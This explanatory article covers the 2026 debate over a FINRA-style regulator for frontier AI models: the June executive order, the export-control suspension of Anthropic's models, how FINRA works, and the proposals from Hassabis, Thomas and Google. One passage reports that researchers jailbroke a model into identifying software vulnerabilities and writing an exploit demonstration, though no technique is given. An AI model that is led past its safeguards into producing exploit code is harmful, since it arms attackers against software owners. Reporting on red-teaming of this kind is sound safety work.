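# The FINRA-like regulator for frontier AI models that the Trump administration considered in 2026

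## What the administration was considering in July 2026, and why

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered setting up an independent regulator to vet the safety of the most capable AI models. The template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bloomberg made the plan public on Friday 17 July, three days after Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal. Claims Journal reprinted the Bloomberg story, and PYMNTS summarised it two days later in *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026).

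Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the proposal, that the new regulator would report to the SEC, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal. President Trump had not yet reviewed it. Wiles usually enters a policy debate only when it carries political risk for the president and needs a lot of coordination between agencies, so the proposal had probably moved beyond the Treasury. On the record, a White House official said only that the administration was considering multiple proposals on AI and cybersecurity. The Treasury did not reply to Bloomberg.

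Bloomberg could not establish what kinds of assessment the regulator would call for, how it would be funded, or what role the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies. The SEC's role needed explaining because the agency regulates securities markets, and the two main companies involved, Anthropic and OpenAI, were still privately held, though both were considering stock-market listings. Bloomberg also described the planned body as an "independent regulatory agency" similar to FINRA, which is not part of the government. This left it unclear whether officials wanted a new government agency or a private association with public backing, and they may not have decided.

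### Frontier models, pre-release testing and CAISI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, uses the term for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Center considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to be clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

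Pre-release testing means examining a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Testers check, for instance, whether the model can find a flaw in a piece of software and write code to exploit it. They also try to get past the model's safeguards, the layers of training and filtering meant to keep users from reaching such capabilities. This is called red-teaming, and a technique that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that before one launch in June 2026, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming a single model's safeguards.

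The federal government does much of its testing of AI models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Trump's officials renamed it, dropping the word "safety". Goldman (2026) reported in May, in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before deployment. CAISI was small for this work. Congress had approved up to $10 million in January to expand it, and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged it underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts. It also relied on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tested.

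### From Mythos to the June order

Trump's advisers came into office opposed to AI regulation, but Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, led them to reconsider. Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities well enough to alarm officials and business leaders. According to Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic thought the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were adequate, and at first let only a handful of organisations use it.

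Restricting Mythos did little more than delay the threat. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), described the worry that other developers' systems would reach the same level, not all of them under the same restrictions, and that criminals would then have the tools defenders were using to find flaws. Bessent was particularly worried about the financial sector, and Wiles was receptive to his concerns, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. By 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, was talking on television about an executive order under which future models would reach the public only once they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

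Trump nearly did not sign the order. He was due to sign it on 21 May in the Oval Office, with several companies' executives planning to attend, but he called off the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The draft, which Politico published the next day, would have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land, industry figures had pushed back, including David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto "czar" and still advised him.

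Trump signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. It cut the 90 days to 30. Politico called this the AI industry's "latest victory", and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) repeated the phrase.

The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its central part, section 3, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of "frontier model" because only cyber ability counts. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was useless at hacking would not be covered.

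The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.

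This text helps explain Bessent's prominence in AI policy. Trump placed the Treasury first among the agencies responsible for section 3 and told it to form a clearinghouse through which the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

Trump also appeared to reject licensing. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. But the clause denies only that section 3 grants such a power. It does not stop officials from using other powers they already have. Trump attached no penalty to staying out of the framework, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or a place among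 the trusted partners.

### The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days later, on 12 June, officials used a different power, export controls. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

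The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later learned that the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, whose concerns had reached the administration through Bessent. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

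If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere everything the controls kept from them. This is the core of Anthropic's complaint that the government had overreacted. The jailbreak was narrow, and the company suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would therefore, in Anthropic's words, "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in this result, but the claim is easy to check because several of the models were on sale to the public. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

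Not everyone sympathized with Anthropic. The company had spent the spring warning how dangerous Mythos was, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quoted, thought those warnings had supplied the government's legal case. Others suspected that the government was acting on a grudge. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness on national security. Nobody else outside the government could tell either, which was a problem with the procedure.

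Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Throughout, the company had opposed these controls but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process with clear and fair rules.

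The government also intervened, more mildly, in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, a family of models whose flagship is called Sol. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to it as a default, because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Sol had stayed below the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's internal safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. On 8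 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

Within about five weeks of an order that disclaimed licensing, the government had taken one company's models off the market and decided when another company could release its own. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. The phrase is polemical but fairly accurate, though the system lacked what normally comes with a licence, such as a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal. Officials and companies ended both episodes through informal negotiation, and by mid-July, according to Lawfare, neither the developers nor apparently the government thought the improvised approach was working.

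### Who wanted a regulator, and who did not

The White House had no single AI policy in these weeks, and several people were trying to shape one. Axios described Lutnick as the man of the moment after the letter to Anthropic, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington under him. Private companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent and saw him as a sober figure. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Sacks had stepped back from daily work and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, so Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was left to carry on their case against heavy regulation. A regulator reporting to the SEC would have moved at least part of the decision away from Lutnick's department, but nobody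 has reported that this was a motive.

Bloomberg's sources said the plan was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms, which wanted to keep AI's cybersecurity risks as low as possible, and Silicon Valley, which wanted consistency. A model like Mythos could search banks' software for vulnerabilities, and under the plan banks would have helped set the safety standards for such models instead of waiting for Anthropic or the Commerce Department to decide. Investors also had reason to want consistency, since a lab is hard to value when its best product could suddenly become unavailable. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target", in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

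These wishes are only partly compatible. A bank that fears an attack on its systems would presumably accept a slow review if it were thorough, while an AI company mostly wants a quick and predictable one. A joint standard-setting body would let the two sides negotiate, but Bloomberg's story gives no indication of how they would settle the difference.

Sacks objected in principle to government approval of models. In a post on X, he recalled that Trump had described AI a year earlier as a worldwide race that the United States would win by favouring innovation, and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." The reasoning is that Washington can delay American models but not Chinese ones, so each week of review gives Chinese companies time to catch up or win customers. Axios reported some support for this. Two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American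 models on cybersecurity, and use of Chinese open-source models had surged as customers looked for lower costs.

Then, on the same Friday as the Bloomberg story, the Chinese start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI-related stocks fell. Sacks called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", in part through the push for government approval of models. The suspension of Fable 5 for 19 days and the restriction of GPT-5.6 for about 12 can hardly explain the quality of a rival model that appeared in mid-July. His criticism is more persuasive as a warning about the harm a permanent system of reviews might do.

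Officials sped up their work on giving the industry clear rules, according to Claims Journal's reprint, so the new model seems to have had the opposite effect from the one Sacks would have wanted. Kimi K3 cannot have been the origin of the plan, which was already with Wiles, but it made the existing confusion look more harmful. Whether Sacks's objection applied to the new regulator depended on whether the body could stop a release or only comment on it, which Bloomberg did not report. Bloomberg judged the plan closer to the voluntary approach of the June order than to the export controls.

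As far as anyone has reported, the regulator does not exist. A draft order to create it circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord instead, as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

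## How FINRA works

FINRA, the model for the stalled regulator, is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. Its members are broker-dealers, the firms that trade shares, bonds and other securities for customers or themselves. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered staff, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). The SEC regulates the same firms but mostly sets broad policy and leaves day-to-day supervision to FINRA.

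Brokerage firms cannot opt out of FINRA, so the word "self-regulatory" is slightly misleading. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) names compulsory membership as one of the FINRA model's key features.

### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

Congress created the SEC in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Stock exchanges already disciplined their own members, but dealers across the country also did a great deal of trading outside the exchanges, and the SEC would have needed to be much larger to police it directly. In June 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which added section 15A to the Exchange Act. This section let an association of dealers register with the SEC and police its own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) did so in 1939.

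NASD membership was voluntary at first, but firms had a strong commercial reason to join because members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all broker-dealers in 1983. The main exception today is for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to.

NASD also founded the Nasdaq stock market, and it owned and regulated that market for decades. It had sold its stake by the end of 2006. In 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokerage firms, and the combined body took the name FINRA. Firms that had belonged to both NASD and the exchange now dealt with one set of examiners instead of two. Both old rulebooks stayed in force, however, and FINRA gradually replaced them with a single one, starting in 2008.

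Compulsory membership also gives FINRA power over individuals. Brokers must register with FINRA and pass its exams. Anyone it bars cannot work for any member firm, which in practice ends their career in the business.

### Money and the board

FINRA takes no money from taxpayers. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* lists operating revenue of $1,623 million and operating expenses of $1,224 million. About two-thirds of the revenue, $1,089 million, comes from regulatory fees, which are mainly a yearly charge on each firm's gross revenue, another on the number of registered people it employs, and a charge on trades. Fees for services such as registration and exams bring in $420 million. Exchanges and other regulators that hire FINRA to work for them pay most of the rest.

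FINRA's board sets its fees and must file any change with the SEC. FINRA (2024) projected that its spending would outpace its revenue, and the board approved several years of fee increases. Trading then boomed, and FINRA returned $150 million to its members. FINRA also has a reserve, built on the proceeds of selling Nasdaq, and the board wants to keep it at a year's spending or more. A new AI body would have no such reserve unless its founders funded one.

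FINRA leaves fines out of its budget because depending on them would give it a reason to impose more. Fines came to $74.2 million in 2025, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The board or its finance committee must approve each use of the money, which can be spent only on certain things, such as investor education and new technology. FINRA does not consider fines when setting staff pay.

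Public governors hold 11 of the board's 22 seats, governors from the industry hold 10, and the chief executive holds the other. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO. Thomas counts 12 public governors, which was correct at the end of June 2026, but FINRA now lists 11 public seats.

Firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), small firms (up to 150 registered people) choose three, large firms (500 or more) choose three, and mid-size firms choose one. In April 2026 there were 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones, so a large firm's vote counted for about 18 times as much as a small firm's. The board appoints the other governors, including all the public ones, from candidates its nominating committee proposes. The board's chair, Scott Curtis, is an executive at the brokerage firm Raymond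 James.

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The new board would be smaller, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. The public majority dates from 1996, when the SEC found that NASD had supervised Nasdaq poorly and that Nasdaq's market makers had too much influence over NASD. FINRA argues that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflict behind that case. If the SEC agrees, anyone who proposes to copy FINRA's board for AI will have to specify whether they mean the old board or the new one.

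### How a rule becomes binding

Rule 2165, on the financial exploitation of older customers, went through the whole process. Brokers sometimes suspected that a relative or a swindler was draining an elderly customer's account, but FINRA's rules gave them no clear protection if they held up a payment. FINRA's staff drafted a rule that would let firms temporarily hold the money, and FINRA published it for comment in October 2015. A year later, FINRA filed a revised version with the SEC, which published it, sought comments again and approved the rule in February 2017. The rule took effect in February 2018, 28 months after the first draft was published.

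A current rule change is moving at a similar pace. In December 2025 FINRA's board approved a change that would make it easier for collective trust funds, which pool retirement savings, to buy newly issued shares (FINRA, 2025). In July 2026 the SEC was taking comments on an amended version (FINRA, 2026). Two years or so is a long time in AI, even if Thomas is right that an industry can write rules faster and more expertly than a government agency.

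Member firms can influence a rule well before the SEC sees it. They sit on FINRA's board and advisory committees, and FINRA asks for their views on possible changes. The SEC's powers over FINRA's rules come from section 19 of the Exchange Act and differ for new and existing rules.

A new FINRA rule normally has no force until the SEC approves it. The SEC must approve a rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act, and must otherwise reject it. In principle, the commissioners cannot block a rule merely because they would have written it differently. They have 45 days from publication, or 90 if they extend the period, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. Even with proceedings and every extension, they must decide within 240 days of publication. If they miss a deadline, the rule counts as approved. Changes to fees and some routine matters take effect as soon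 as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

The SEC can also change an SRO's existing rules without the SRO's consent. Section 19(c), which APECCP reprints, allows it to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. The SEC must do this through its own rulemaking, with public notice and a chance to comment. It must also find the change necessary or appropriate to ensure that the SRO is administered fairly, to make its rules consistent with the Exchange Act, or, on a broader ground, to further the Act's purposes. The power does not extend to clearing agencies, the SROs that settle trades.

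Congress rewrote section 19 in 1975 to strengthen the SEC's powers and make them the same for every kind of SRO, according to a note on the statute reprinted by CustomsMobile. Thomas says the SEC rarely edits an SRO's rules. Its power to do so probably still matters, because FINRA cannot stop a change simply by refusing to propose it.

### From an examination to a federal court

FINRA enforces its own rules and the federal securities laws. Many cases start with an examination, in which FINRA staff review a firm's records and question its employees. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms chosen according to risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint. Most cases that lead to a penalty end in a settlement. If the firm or broker contests the charge, the case can go through four more stages, as John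 Saad's did.

Saad was a regional director at an insurance company and its brokerage affiliate. In 2006 he claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken and for a mobile phone he had bought for somebody outside the firm, and the firm dismissed him. FINRA investigated, and in 2007 its enforcement department filed a complaint. A hearing panel, which normally consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, barred him from working for any member firm.

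He appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeal body. The council has members from inside and outside the industry, and FINRA's *Election Notice* (2025) lists a law professor among the newest members. The council upheld the bar in 2009. Saad then appealed to the SEC, which can confirm, reduce or cancel a penalty but not increase it. The SEC upheld the bar in 2010.

The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. In 2013 it ruled that the SEC had ignored facts in Saad's favour, including that his employer had dismissed him before FINRA acted, and sent the case back. The SEC upheld the bar again. In 2017 the court returned the case a second time so that the SEC could consider a new Supreme Court decision on penalties. It let the bar stand in 2020, 14 years after the false expense claims that began the case.

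Few cases take nearly this long, and FINRA does not have to wait for the courts. An appeal to the SEC puts a fine or a temporary suspension on hold, but not a bar or an expulsion, so someone like Saad stays barred from the industry during his appeal. The same court has now set one limit on this. In a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, it stopped FINRA from expelling the firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the merits.

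FINRA cannot send anyone to prison. In 2025 it barred 187 people and suspended 235, but expelled only one firm. It also referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

### Agencies, standards groups, auditors and other SROs

People who call for "independent oversight" of AI can mean several different arrangements. The table sets FINRA beside three of them.

| | Who writes the rules | Who must obey | Who punishes |
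|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its staff and board, with the SEC's approval | Nearly all US broker-dealers and their registered staff | FINRA, subject to appeal to the SEC and the courts |
| A government agency, such as the SEC | The agency, within powers that Congress gave it | Everyone the statute covers | The agency, or a court at its request |
| A voluntary standards group, such as the International Organization for Standardization | Committees of experts, many of them from industry | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Nobody, though a certifier can withdraw a certificate |
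| A private auditor | Usually somebody else, such as an accounting standards board | The client, as far as law or contract requires | Nobody directly, though the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts |

FINRA's powers over firms most resemble those of a government agency, but its funding and board most resemble those of a trade association. Testing of AI models in 2026 looked more like private auditing. Outside testers got access at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). By contrast, the law requires public companies to publish audited accounts, which gives their auditors legal backing.

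Congress has also used the SRO model outside finance, varying the design each time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the companies that run the power grid, with oversight from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC began in 1968 as a voluntary industry body. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress authorized mandatory standards. In 2006 FERC chose NERC to write and enforce them.

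NERC's trustees are independent of the industry, but the industry votes on the standards. FERC has less power over those standards than the SEC has over FINRA's rules. It can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a specific matter, but it cannot write the standard itself. According to Thomas, it also cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. He would let an AI supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO failed to produce a good one.

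The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is much younger. Until Congress passed a statute in 2020, state racing commissions set most of the rules on doping and track safety, and the rules varied from state to state. The Authority, a private non-profit, now writes national rules under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Five of its nine directors come from outside the industry. At first the FTC could only approve or reject the Authority's rules, but in 2022, after an appeals court found that arrangement unconstitutional, Congress let the FTC change them as well. The FTC is a consumer-protection and competition agency with no particular expertise in horse racing, which shows that Congress has been willing to pick a supervisor from outside the field.

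### What an AI body would lack at the start

An AI body would need a statute to do what FINRA does. Broker-dealers obey FINRA because the Exchange Act requires them to belong and the SEC and the courts back its penalties. Without an equivalent law, an AI company could resign from the body whenever it disliked a decision. Thomas considers legislation essential to make membership compulsory and rules binding, and to exempt competing developers from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on safety.

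Congress would also have to define who the members would be. "Broker" and "dealer" have been legal terms since 1934, and regulators and courts have had decades to settle the doubtful cases. "Frontier developer" has no agreed meaning, and any definition would cover few companies. FINRA has 3,200 member firms, so no single firm can easily threaten its budget or control its elections. In a body with perhaps half a dozen large members, losing one could seriously reduce its funding.

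Settled rules would be the hardest thing for an AI regulator to supply. When FINRA opened in 2007, it took over the rulebooks of NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, and NERC had written voluntary standards for decades before it could enforce any. An AI body would have much less to inherit, and Nguyen and colleagues say there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". FINRA's own work would not help much either, because its examiners mostly check how firms behave and do not test the securities those firms sell. FINRA's closest equivalent to pre-release testing is Rule 5110, which it asked the SEC to amend in January (SEC, 2026). Under that rule, a firm generally cannot take part in a public offering until FINRA has reviewed the underwriters' fees and terms and raised no objection. FINRA does not judge whether the securities are a good investment.

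Saad's case took so long because of a dispute over the penalty, not over whether false expense claims were wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could not agree on whether one narrow jailbreak made a model too dangerous to sell. An AI regulator would have to settle that question before it had a rule to enforce.

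## Demis Hassabis's proposal and where it came from

Demis Hassabis proposed that the regulator start without binding rules, and that its tests become compulsory once they had proved reliable. He published the plan on 14 July 2026 in the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

Hassabis thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. He expects its impact to be perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, and to come ten times as fast. He writes that frontier models already create cybersecurity problems, and that nuclear and biological threats may soon follow. Developers will also have to keep control of systems that act on their own and improve themselves. He is confident that people can solve these technical problems if they give themselves time. But companies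 and countries are racing one another, and advances at the frontier "are outpacing our understanding of the technology".

If labs release models faster than anyone can examine them, an outside examiner is useful whether AGI is three years away or thirty. Hassabis's forecast matters more for how quickly the regulator would have to adapt. He wants tests that change perhaps every quarter, whereas FINRA took more than two years to bring in a rule on elderly customers' accounts.

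### The Standards Body

Hassabis proposes that the United States create a Standards Body, either a public-private partnership or an SRO, under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include leading independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to run and modify. The body would write the test protocols. In areas related to national security, it would run the tests with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, the government research centres whose work includes nuclear weapons.

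A model would be "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks chosen by the Standards Body, and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis would encourage these labs to publish model cards with each model's technical details, keep their internal cybersecurity strong, vet key staff, and put enough resources into safety and security research. If someone found a critical vulnerability after a release, the lab would work with the body to deal with it.

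Hassabis says that the test would become compulsory, but he does not say that these practices would. A lab might therefore need its model to pass the test but still be free to neglect its own cybersecurity. This is a gap because a thief who copied the model could remove the safeguards that had helped it pass.

Models below the frontier would be exempt, and Hassabis gives models from start-ups and universities as examples. The exemption depends on the model, so a start-up whose model reached the benchmarks would become a Frontier Lab. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* slightly misstates this by describing start-ups and academics as exempt. The framework could also apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed.

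### From voluntary review to a required pass

At first, labs would voluntarily share their models with the Standards Body for up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in Trump's June order. Hassabis hopes prestige will attract them, since only the makers of the most capable models could call themselves Frontier Labs. He gives the body no power in this phase to delay a model that does badly.

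The compulsory phase could "quickly follow" once the test protocol had been shown to be "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. A frightening new model would not by itself make the test compulsory, although Hassabis says the system could be "ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, even to the point of coordinating a slowdown.

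Hassabis does not say who would decide that the test works. A lab that disliked the test could go on finding faults in it for years, while the Standards Body would gain power by declaring its own work a success. The federal supervisor would be a more natural judge. Hassabis does not mention Congress either, though a rule that keeps products off the American market needs some legal authority. He also does not say what evidence would show that the test works, how long the voluntary phase might last, or whether a lab could appeal against a failed test.

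Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the scientific director of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, objected to the plan's voluntary start. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, he understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the body's standards.

It makes sense not to set a date in advance for mandatory testing, because nobody should have to pass a test that does not work. But Hassabis could have named who decides whether the test works, which would have had far fewer drawbacks. Without someone to make that decision, the voluntary phase could easily become permanent. NASD and NERC both stayed voluntary for decades, until Congress stepped in.

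The voluntary phase also gives foreign developers little reason to take part. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that the only incentive Hassabis offers them is access to the American market, and the Standards Body could not withhold that access until its test became compulsory.

### Mark Thomas's article

Mark Thomas had proposed an SRO for AI eleven weeks earlier, when he was a student at Harvard Law School. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) based his case on competition between the labs. A company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers, and may then lose the investors who would have funded its next model. His examples were Anthropic, which had dropped a safety guarantee for new models because competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which had cut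 the time it spent on safety testing before release.

Thomas thought an ordinary government agency would struggle to fix this. The developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, government salaries are too low to attract many people who could interpret it, and the technology changes faster than the law. Lawsuits come too late if the harm is irreversible. He therefore wanted the companies to write rules together that would bind every competitor at once, and a government agency to have the power to approve or change those rules.

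Under his plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join the SRO. The thresholds might be based on computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency would then recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk, as the SRO. Every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI already belonged to the forum. Each member firm would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors.

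In Thomas's example, a lab builds a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The SRO's rules require the lab to submit the results of further tests before release. If those results are inadequate, the lab must make the model safer or hold it back. If the lab releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend it and impose a fine. The supervising agency might also be able to sue if the SRO does nothing.

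By the end of July, Thomas had changed his mind on two points. He wanted member companies to elect the industry's board members, because one seat per firm would make the board too large and give each firm more opportunity to push for rules that suited it. He also wanted to build the supervisor out of CAISI, which he had earlier preferred to leave as it was.

Thomas and Hassabis differ most over the voluntary phase. Thomas's argument depends on compulsory membership, because a careful lab loses nothing to a rival that has to follow the same rules. In Hassabis's voluntary phase, a lab could skip the review and release its model up to a month before a competitor that took part. This is a serious problem for his plan, because Hassabis himself says the labs are in an extremely intense race.

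The government's actions in June may have made this problem less serious. After the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, a lab that skipped a voluntary review risked a sudden order that could delay it by more than 30 days. Labs might well volunteer to avoid that, but their participation would then depend on a fear of the government that could fade, rather than on the statute Thomas wanted.

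### Google's FARO

In June, Google took up the SRO idea in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, that industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Google clearly drew on Thomas's article, which it links to in its description of the FARO.

The precedents Google cites include FINRA, NERC, state bar associations and the American Medical Association. The American Medical Association is a poor example, since American doctors can practise without joining it. Google argues more convincingly that a FARO could pay market salaries and that its staff could hold the security clearances needed to see classified information about threats.

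Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google suggested a threshold based on the computing power used in training until someone could write a better one based on what models can do. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Google named the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors and mentioned the SEC only as the overseer of existing bodies.

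The FARO would do much less testing than Hassabis's Standards Body, at least in its early years. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, setting out the levels of risk it recognised and what it would do at each. Independent auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The developer could respond to their findings before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards.

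These audits would catch a company that broke its promises, but one that had promised little could pass easily. Google saw them as a first step. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, labs "could be required" to submit the models themselves to independent auditors. It is less clear how binding the early audits would be. Google's president of global affairs called them voluntary when he introduced the plan on 25 June (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

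The FARO takes up only part of the paper. Google wanted existing law, with some amendments, to deal with most other uses of AI, including its effects on jobs, children, copyright and privacy. *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, published in Tech Policy Press, objected that Google was "helping define what counts as an AI problem" by drawing this line. The criticism is fair, since a regulator for rare catastrophes would not cover most of Google's AI products. But Google also asked for some new federal duties on everyday products, such as suicide-prevention protocols for chatbots and watermarks on AI-generated content.

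Hassabis had also raised the idea publicly before his essay. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June, he called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*. He and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made their case at a lunch attended by Trump, French president Emmanuel Macron and about a dozen technology executives. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

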